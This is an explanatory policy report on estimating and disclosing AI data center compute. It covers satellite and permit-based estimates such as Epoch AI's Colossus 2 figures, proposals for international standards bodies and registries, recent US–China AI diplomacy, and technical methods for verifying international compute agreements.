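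Permits add details that the images leave unclear. Because diesel generators pollute the air, a data center normally needs an air permit, which lists the number and capacity of its generators. Companies often install enough backup generators for the whole site, so their total capacity gives a rough estimate of peak power. This estimate can be too low for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have too little backup to run at full power. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

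### From fans to megawatts and chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a good guide to computing power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

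The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling for these towers. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Epoch AI has been able to check its cooling model against a data center's true cooling capacity in only two cases. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate from a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. The researchers had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. The estimates also depend on someone identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building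 of that size.

Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, gives the number of chips. The type of chip is usually an educated guess. Epoch AI estimates which chips each company has been buying and assumes that they go into service one quarter later. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. A wrong guess about the chip makes the compute estimate wrong even if the power figure is right.

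### Colossus 2, from cleared land to a million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) records how SpaceXAI's site in Memphis grew:

| Date | Evidence from images | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| Sept. 8, 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | 0 | 0 |
| Oct. 19, 2025 | Turbines appear connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
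| Apr. 6, 2026 | First array of large condensers running, second half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power; third building half roofed | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The images suggest that the first cluster started up between September 8 and October 19, 2025. The S-1, the document SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the cluster. Epoch AI takes the power figure to cover only the AI servers and multiplies it by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. Each processor counts as about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 278,000 H100-equivalents. If SpaceX meant all the computing equipment, the power estimate would drop to 210 MW and the compute estimate would stay the same.

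The June figure also depends on the S-1, which describes an expansion of at least 220,000 chips and over 400 MW. Epoch AI judged from the images that SpaceXAI had completed the expansion. But the visible cooling could support only about 850 MW of computing equipment and the power supply about 900 MW, both slightly below the published 946 MW. Those gaps are small for this kind of estimate, but they show that the figure's precision comes from the company's filing, while the images mainly confirm that the claim is plausible.

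Epoch AI's estimates are generally within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, which would put the site between 676 and 1,324 MW. The uncertainty is probably smaller here because SpaceX disclosed its chip counts. Estimates also go out of date quickly. A later edition of Epoch AI's database raises the estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which moves it ahead of New Carlisle in power.

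At Colossus 2, less than eight months passed between the first land clearing and the first cluster. Sites in the database usually take longer to build, from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Even at Colossus 2, the images gave outsiders slightly more warning than the quarterly reports BIS proposed in 2024, which would have covered clusters planned within six months. But cleared land does not show how many chips the owner intends to install.

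### The AI supercomputer dataset

Pilz and colleagues searched for machines instead of construction sites. They ran web searches for successive 12-day periods from 2019 to early 2025 and used a language model to extract the names of AI supercomputers from over 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand and combined with other lists to build a dataset of about 500 machines. They calculated growth rates from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

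The performance of these leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from faster ones. Power needs grew 2.0-fold a year and hardware costs 1.9-fold. Growth seems to have sped up since. Compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The newer figures count whole sites, though, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

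Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. In 2019 a government could learn about many of the leading machines from its own laboratories' budgets. Most now belong to companies, which may prefer to withhold such information from competitors. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure.

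The United States had about 75% of the total 16-bit performance and China 15%, a fivefold lead. In H100-equivalents the lead was nearly eightfold, at 850,000 to 110,000, because Pilz and colleagues rated each chip by its speed at the lowest precision it supports. Two governments could therefore accept the same list of machines but disagree about the size of the gap if they had not agreed on a unit.

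The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies widely by company. About 43% of Meta's reported H100s are included, but only 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. The dataset also includes under 4% of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Nvidia gains customers when buyers publicize large clusters, while Google has little reason to publicize chips it uses internally. Because coverage is so uneven, Pilz and colleagues did not compare individual companies. They consider the shift to private ownership robust, and it may be larger than the data show, since companies publish less about their machines than governments do.

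### How much outsiders still miss

Coverage has improved since then. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented a database of 13 US sites that held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains that Epoch AI calculates the total from chip sales, using financial reports and analysts' estimates.

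Smaller sites account for part of what is missing. Epoch AI generally includes a US site only if it will have roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, enough for about 79,000 H100s. Measured at 16 bits, that is below the threshold for clusters in Biden's order, but it is about 100 times the 759 chips at which the November export rule applies. Public tracking could have helped enforce the order, but it is almost useless for finding a rented cluster of 800 chips. Some larger sites are also hard to measure. For example, Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious external fans.

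In China, researchers have to infer more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia, where blurred colors above the cooling towers showed that fans were turning. Water vapor and parked cars were further signs of activity. Epoch AI estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C and that about 76% of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the wider development zone.

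The assumption about chips matters most. If the same 170 MW ran the mix of chips at Colossus 2, the campus would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, but the fans would look the same. The guess is sensible at Horinger because Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips, but it would be much riskier at a site whose owner might have bought smuggled Nvidia chips.

Images also cannot show who uses a site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The public learned of the change from the deal, since it required no visible work on the roof. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of sites names neither the owner nor the user of the chips at DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site that Epoch AI lists at 473 MW. Under the November export rule, a supplier to that site would have to find out whether Chinese companies rent capacity there.

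A site's capacity also doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, and an owner can divide a site among many jobs. Pilz and colleagues tried to match the 25 largest known training runs to the machines that ran them. They found a plausible machine for about half of the runs, but official confirmation for only about a third.

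### What a reporting law would add

A law that required only an address, approximate power and an opening date would mostly confirm what outsiders already know about the largest US sites. That would still have some value, because a regulator could compare each declaration with an independent estimate. If SpaceXAI had declared 400 MW for Colossus 2 in June, a regulator could have used the images to show that the figure was wrong, but could not have ruled out a figure of 800 MW, which is within the normal margin of error.

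A disclosure law would add much more to the public evidence if it required owners to report the type and number of chips, the main customers, and the split between training and inference. Owners can find the chip details and customers in their purchase records and contracts, while a satellite analyst may never learn them. Reports would also add information about smaller sites, although the power reports that several governments require or plan to require would not identify the chips inside.

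Images also cannot show what a data center costs. Epoch AI assumes that every site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for construction. An early draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt ($2.7 billion per gigawatt), according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, but SpaceX deleted the number from a later version. If that number excludes the chips, the comparable Epoch AI figure is the one for construction, which is more than four times as high.

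Outside tracking already depends on legal duties that have nothing to do with AI. Air-quality law required many of the permits, and securities law required SpaceX to file an S-1. If a state exempted data centers from air permits, they would be harder to track. A short public form listing chips would improve the estimates for every site whose operator filed one.

### Whether a public map is a security risk

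A detailed public map could save an attacker some research. Cleanview, which also tracks the Colossus sites, identifies the former power plant in Mississippi that generates electricity for Colossus 2 and describes the lines that carry the electricity to the buildings. A saboteur would find these details useful, and a hostile military could use a ranked list of sites to choose targets.

Defenders of the map reply that serious adversaries do not need it, because a large state has its own satellites and anyone can buy commercial images. The research firm SemiAnalysis already sells companies a private model that also uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Taking down the free version would mainly leave residents, legislators and smaller governments with less information.

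This reply is convincing for a site's location, owner and approximate size. It is weaker for power supply details, which raise the same problem as the generator fuel figures in Warner's bill. A public map could omit those details and still be useful for policy. The reply also does not cover facts that only a reporting law could reveal, such as which building holds a particular developer's chips. Owners could give those facts to a regulator in confidence.

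Publicity can also make future tracking harder. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions, and in 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese machines because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later been redacted or replaced with malware. A government that wanted to monitor foreign sites, alone or under a treaty, might therefore publish its estimates but keep some of its sources secret.

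## International measurement standards and proposals for a standards body

An international standard for compute can mean a common way to measure it, such as an agreed unit for comparing two countries' clusters. It can also mean a common rule, such as requiring every owner of a cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s to report it. A third meaning is a certificate that a state has enacted and enforces the common rule. Measurement standards for data centers already exist, but they cover energy much better than compute. International rules and certificates for compute are still proposals.

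### Measuring data centers and national compute

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of standards for data centers called ISO/IEC 30134. The series defines indicators for power usage effectiveness (PUE), renewable energy, reused heat, carbon emissions, water use, and the efficiency and utilization of servers. National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones, vote on ISO's standards. The standards are voluntary, but a government can make one binding by writing it into law.

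PUE is a familiar ratio, but it still needs a careful definition. Under the ISO/IEC series, operators calculate it over a full year and have to state where they measured the energy their computing equipment used. If the meter is far from the equipment, losses in the wiring between them count as computing energy, which makes the PUE look better than it is.

Using an annual PUE can also produce a wrong estimate of how many chips a site has. Suppose a site draws 130 MW on the hottest day of the year, when its PUE is 1.3, but has an annual PUE of 1.1. Its computing equipment then draws 100 MW, enough for about 79,000 H100s. An analyst who divided 130 MW by the annual PUE would get 118 MW and about 93,000 H100s.

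Most of these indicators are ratios, so they do not measure total computing power. For example, two sites that each use 120 gigawatt-hours a year, 100 of them for computing, both have a PUE of 1.2, even if one has chips that do twice as much arithmetic per watt and can therefore do twice as much computing. The indicator for server efficiency, which divides the servers' maximum performance by their maximum power, would show this difference but not how many servers there are.

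The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has worked on counting the AI compute available in each country. One of its methods counts public cloud regions, which are groups of data centers from which a provider rents out computing power, and records what kinds of AI chips they offer. This shows whether developers can rent advanced chips in their own country. But the method counts a region with 1,000 chips the same as one with 100,000, and it leaves out clusters that companies keep for their own use, such as Meta's.

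Neither the ISO/IEC series nor the OECD's count of cloud regions defines how to add up the compute of a cluster, a country or a training run. A standard for that purpose would have to settle at least four points:

- the bit length at which to measure a chip's speed, and whether to assume sparsity;
- how close together or how well connected machines must be to count as one cluster;
- whether to include chips that are in storage, broken or waiting for power;
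- which country a chip belongs to.

Which country a chip should count toward is the hardest question to settle on technical grounds. If an American cloud company keeps 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips could count toward Malaysia's total by location, the United States' by ownership or China's by use. Each method suits a different purpose. A grid planner needs the location, while a government worried about a rival's AI program would care most about the user. A declaration could list all three, which would also help countries avoid counting the same chips twice.

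The European Commission's guidelines cover training runs in far more detail than the American laws do, but other governments don't have to follow them. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a global format for reporting a related figure, energy use. Each AI system would carry a machine-readable "manifest" with standard entries on bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. The developer would have to report the energy used in the final training run, and could add the energy used in experiments and earlier versions.

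A distilled model's manifest would also have to link to its parent's manifest, including the energy used to train the parent. That would fill a gap in the European count, which leaves out the parent's training. But energy is a poor substitute for FLOP, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs half as much energy on chips that are twice as efficient. A developer would have to add the chip type and utilization, or simply the FLOP count, before a regulator could compare the training run with a compute threshold.

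Wasi and colleagues expect such a format to spread through government purchasing. They cite the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which became a common requirement without a treaty, after a US executive order and later purchasing rules. The same route could work for compute because governments buy a lot of cloud services and could ask suppliers for standard reports. Purchasing rules would not reach a laboratory that sells nothing to governments. Wasi and colleagues also warn that large companies can capture a standard and make it expensive for smaller ones to follow.

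### An organization that certifies states

A common measurement does not oblige anyone to disclose anything. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would give states a reason to adopt common rules. It would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into law, and its own regulator supervises the companies there.
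3. The IAIO audits the state's system and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and can also stop exporting AI chips to them.

Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could eventually require a state to enforce these trade limits. Normally each country would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this requirement, a country that kept trading with the violator would risk its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

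All states could join the International AI Organization (IAIO). Trager and colleagues want its board to include countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. They discuss weighted votes and permanent seats, which could persuade powerful states to join but would make the body somewhat less fair. Poorer countries could participate cheaply, because the IAIO could monitor companies for states that lack their own inspectors. Richer members would presumably pay for this monitoring.

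Tracking chips is optional in the IAIO model, and Trager and colleagues recommend only that governments explore a registry of AI hardware with a unique identifier for each chip. The minimum standards could require every state to collect cluster reports, but members would have to agree to this first.

### The models in aviation, shipping and banking

The IAIO borrows from three existing bodies, which check governments and leave most of the penalties to others:

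| Body | What it checks | What a state risks if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | States' oversight of aviation | Other states can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | States' compliance with shipping standards | Other states' ports can refuse or detain its ships |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Money-laundering laws and how well authorities apply them | Public listing and closer scrutiny of its transactions |
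| Proposed IAIO | States' oversight of civilian AI | Limits on its AI-related exports and its chip imports |

ICAO publishes the results of its audits, and national authorities enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short. China recognizes foreign flight crew licenses only if they meet ICAO standards. National authorities can act quickly because they don't need an international vote. After a Russian charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian airport where the plane had taken off.

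Shipping has a similar system. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has no enforcement powers, but even ships from compliant states can face costly inspections and delays after visiting ports in a non-compliant state. Shipping companies therefore have a reason to avoid those ports, which adds to the pressure on the non-compliant state's government.

The anti-money-laundering model may be the most useful for compute disclosure because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines whether authorities carry out their laws effectively. An auditor who reviewed only legislation would have given the EU's data center database the top rating in its first year, even though many operators filed nothing.

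There is some evidence for using trade as an incentive. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. But the import ban would be harder to enforce than standards for planes and ships, which airports can turn away and ports can detain. A customs officer can't see whether a company used an uncertified country's AI model to design a car, so importers would need records of which AI systems every supplier had used. Limits on chip exports would be much easier to apply, because chips are physical products made by few companies.

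The export limits would put the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign chips and little on the United States, where Nvidia designs the chips to be withheld. The import ban would hurt American companies, but it would also badly hurt economies that rely on American AI, because they would have to reject goods made with it. China already faces US limits on chips, so threatening to withhold more would have a limited effect. The IAIO therefore seems better suited to bringing other countries into a system that the United States and China support than to forcing either of them to join.

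Trager and colleagues leave inspections of companies mainly to national regulators, partly to protect trade secrets. States are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to learn about other countries' technology, and AI laboratories would have similar worries about foreign inspectors. But a national regulator may be reluctant to expose its country's most valuable company. If the regulator left a large cluster out of its records, an IAIO auditor who checked only its procedures might never find out.

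The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues expect the most serious risks to appear first in the private sector and consider civilian rules easier to negotiate. This is a reasonable start, but a complete count of a country's compute would have to include its military clusters. If a government moved 100,000 H100s from a public laboratory to its defense ministry, its civilian total would fall while its ability to train models stayed the same.

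### A G7 proposal to register compute

In May 2024, the Centre for Future Generations proposed that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, support the creation of an International Compute Governance Consortium (ICGC). Any country could join, and the members would govern it together. The consortium would first collect information about who owns and uses compute, then develop standards for its responsible use.

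The consortium would run the global registry of large clusters described earlier. It would also publish an annual report estimating the world's total AI compute and projecting its growth. Outside researchers such as Epoch AI now do this work. It would set compute thresholds for high-risk training, revise them regularly, and study the economic, social and environmental effects of how compute is distributed.

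That is a very broad set of tasks for a new organization. The registry needs little more than agreed definitions and reliable reports, while countries could argue for years about how to distribute chips fairly. Starting with the registry would also show whether members were willing to share data before they negotiated limits on its use.

The plan has no funding formula and no penalty for a state that does not join or reports incomplete figures. Its registry would be mandatory for cluster owners, but each government would have to require this through its own law. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations could cite Biden's order as a precedent, but the order has since been repealed, and American participation would probably need new legislation.

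Even without China, a G7 registry could cover most publicly documented compute, since the United States alone accounts for about three-quarters of Pilz and colleagues' dataset. The Centre for Future Generations wants to use the G20, which includes China and India, to widen participation. China would have little reason to reveal its clusters to a body founded by its rivals unless it got comparable information about their clusters.

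### What the Pax Silica declaration covers

Governments have since made two sets of international commitments on AI, but neither creates such a body. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure AI supply chains, was launched in December 2025. On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

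The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, does not require disclosure of compute. It defines the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that the signatories want to protect. The first include the goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the second includes ports, communications networks and energy systems. The signatories treat unauthorized exposure of the data flowing through that infrastructure as a possible harm, so the declaration focuses more on protecting information than on sharing it.

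The declaration also provides for working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chain cooperation, supply chain security hubs, and security and resilience. A group on supply chains could agree on a common way to record chip shipments, but the declaration does not require it to. The text contains no technical units, thresholds, audits or penalties.

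Membership does not guarantee access to chips either. On November 16, a day after Singapore signed, the Commerce Department issued the rule that requires licenses to export advanced chips there. A certificate under the IAIO model would be more useful to Singapore if it replaced at least some of those licenses.

China objected to Pax Silica. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026). The coalition could still develop standards for its own members, but it is an unlikely forum for agreeing on standards with China.

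### The US–China dialogue and the November summit

Separately, the White House announced a U.S.-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a communication channel for serious incidents, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet working and the two governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

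On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange could lead to a common way of measuring what models can do, but neither government would learn from it how many chips the other has.

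Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. Bessent described a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

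The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. China's summary of the talks did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

None of the publicly reported commitments from the September or November meetings requires either country to disclose compute. A further agreement seems possible but difficult. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes American support for an IAIO unlikely while he is president. A limited deal with Xi would fit his position better, and Reuters expected the two men to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

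The United States and China could most easily agree on units of compute, because they could settle how to count an H100 or a Huawei Ascend chip without revealing any clusters. Declaring total compute would be much harder for China. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute through 2025. Declaring those chips could help American investigators find out who supplied them, but leaving them out would make the declaration false. China might therefore want the United States to promise not to use the figures to enforce its export controls.

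## How an international compute agreement could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to declare their compute, each would still want to know whether the other had left anything out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks, and rival governments have even less reason to trust each other's declarations. Checking gets harder if the agreement also limits how the declared chips may be used. For example, the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict the scale of AI training.

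*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international compute agreements and finds that most of their measures deal with chips that inspectors already know about. Fewer deal with tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. This is a serious gap, because inspectors who cannot find hidden sites can monitor only the compute that a state chooses to show them.

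### Declaring chips and reconciling the totals

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to start verification with existing tools. Each state would list its data centers with AI chips, count the chips, and enter their owners and locations in a registry. Inspectors would then visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips was there. If chips could be removed between visits, cameras and guarded perimeters could be used to monitor them continuously. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry could be ready in under a year, and inspections need no new technology. The main obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

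Counting the chips in declared buildings does not reveal chips that are somewhere else, so inspectors also need an independent total:

chips a state should have = domestic production + imports − exports − documented scrap

Suppose factory and sales records imply that a state has acquired 2.3 million H100s and exported none. The state documents scrapping 100,000 and declares 2 million. The missing 200,000 might be spare parts or chips in transit, but they could also form two clusters that each meet the threshold in Biden's order, if performance is measured at 16-bit precision. Inspectors could ask for the serial numbers and trace each shipment. Smuggling would also appear as a shortfall, in the country the seller shipped the chips to.

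The small number of suppliers makes this arithmetic possible. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, so inspectors could compare a factory's reported output with its memory purchases. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without those inspections, a state with its own chip industry, such as China, could understate its production and its stock by the same amount, and the totals would still match.

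Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would reduce the untraced remainder to about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size could still finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in days.

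### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images are much better for finding large data centers than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every smaller one. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and their electricity use would resemble that of millions of other businesses.

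Inspectors have to find smaller sites if an agreement sets a lower ceiling on training compute. Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% utilization, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP but only three days for one of 10^24.

A state that hid its clusters would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. But their 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Employees could also report a secret site, although small sites employ few people. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward, and would search for secret data centers as a supplement.

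### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator lists its jobs and inspectors confirm as many as they can. The operator complies if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours at full 16-bit speed, so to rule out such a run that month, inspectors would have to confirm how over 44 million, or about 61%, were used. If a tenth of the site's hours stayed unconfirmed, the unconfirmed total would pass 28 million in about four months. Ten such sites would reach that total in 12 days, which would be enough for the run if a developer could spread it across them.

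Researchers have proposed four main ways to verify computing jobs. Most use hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.

| Method | What it can prove | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored training records | Which training run a sampled chip took part in | Hashes and the properties of the run | Research design |
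| Repeated computation | That declared jobs ran as described | Whether the results match | Pilot in development |
| Network sensors | That declared jobs explain the data entering and leaving | Hashes of the traffic | Detailed design, pilot in development |
| Meters in chips | How many operations a chip performed | A count, or more in some designs | No working prototype |

### Stored training records and sampled chips

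Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the most complete early scheme. It works in four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in control software briefly pauses it, copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage and records their hash.
2. The operator keeps a "training transcript" for each model, with the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
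3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator supplies the transcript that produced those weights. Both sides test it by repeating parts of the training on a cluster they trust.

The pauses have to be random because an operator that knew the schedule could load false weights just beforehand. The weights work as a fingerprint because they have so many possible values. An operator that had secretly trained a forbidden model would have to invent a permitted training run that ended with exactly the same weights. Shavit considers that very difficult but has not proved it impossible.

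Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s completes a run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The run would occupy at least 3,800 chips, so inspecting about 63 random chips a month, or 771 a year, gives a 90% chance of finding one with an incriminating snapshot. This 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the permitted part of a run is not evidence of a violation. To enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would therefore have to calculate their sample size for half that amount.

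Shavit's worldwide estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate is still useful because the assumed stock equals 30 million H100s, and sales through 2025 had already reached two-thirds of that. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require roughly ten times as many inspectors.

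The scheme protects secrets fairly well, since training data and weights go only to the trusted cluster, but it has substantial technical problems. Older chips lack the necessary security features, and the control software cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and an operator could misuse that exemption. Nobody has shown that the transcript test would catch every forgery, and Ansari classifies this kind of proof of training as still requiring research and development.

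### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors could also pick declared jobs at random, repeat them on trusted machines and compare the results. If the operator misreports a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so the method suits inference services that handle enormous numbers of requests.

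Calculations are difficult to repeat exactly because different chips or software can round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking an AI provider's work, addresses this with two tests. The hashes must match exactly, which shows that nobody altered the records, but the recalculated numbers only have to agree within a small tolerance. The calculation runs in a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. A hostile state could exploit the tolerance by hiding information in deviations too small to fail the test.

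Repeating a job shows that it could have produced the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors have to combine this method with the count of chip-hours. Repeating the job also helps them check that count, because it shows roughly how long the work takes. If an operator claimed 100 hours for a 60-hour job, it would have to explain the other 40 hours.

The operator's weights and data must enter the trusted data center, so a leak could expose a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" because each government would need confidence that the other had not rigged it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines repeated computation with network sensors on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo makes this kind of equipment, so it stands to gain if the idea is adopted,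 but a physical pilot is an advance on the designs of 2023, which existed only on paper.

### Sensors on network links and power supplies

With a sensor outside the chip, inspectors don't have to trust the chip's own security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later choose a hash and have the operator send the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether a declared job explains the data.

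The device also removes places to hide messages by changing the timing of data packets and rewriting spare header fields, using random numbers that both sides help generate. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they get only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

The device cannot stop an operator from running a secret job, but it is meant to stop the operator from sending out the results. Small leaks may be tolerable, because a hidden channel of one kilobyte per second would take more than 60 years to transmit two terabytes of weights. Someone could still carry the weights out on a disk, so the building would also need physical monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The operator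 would also have to store the original traffic for as long as the agreement required.

Network equipment could restrict training more directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. That would leave enough capacity for text inference but too little for an efficient large training run, and inspectors would never need to see the code. They consider this especially promising. Ansari is more skeptical and points to newer training methods that need about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is still unclear whether these methods work for frontier models, so relying only on slow links to enforce a treaty would be a considerable risk.

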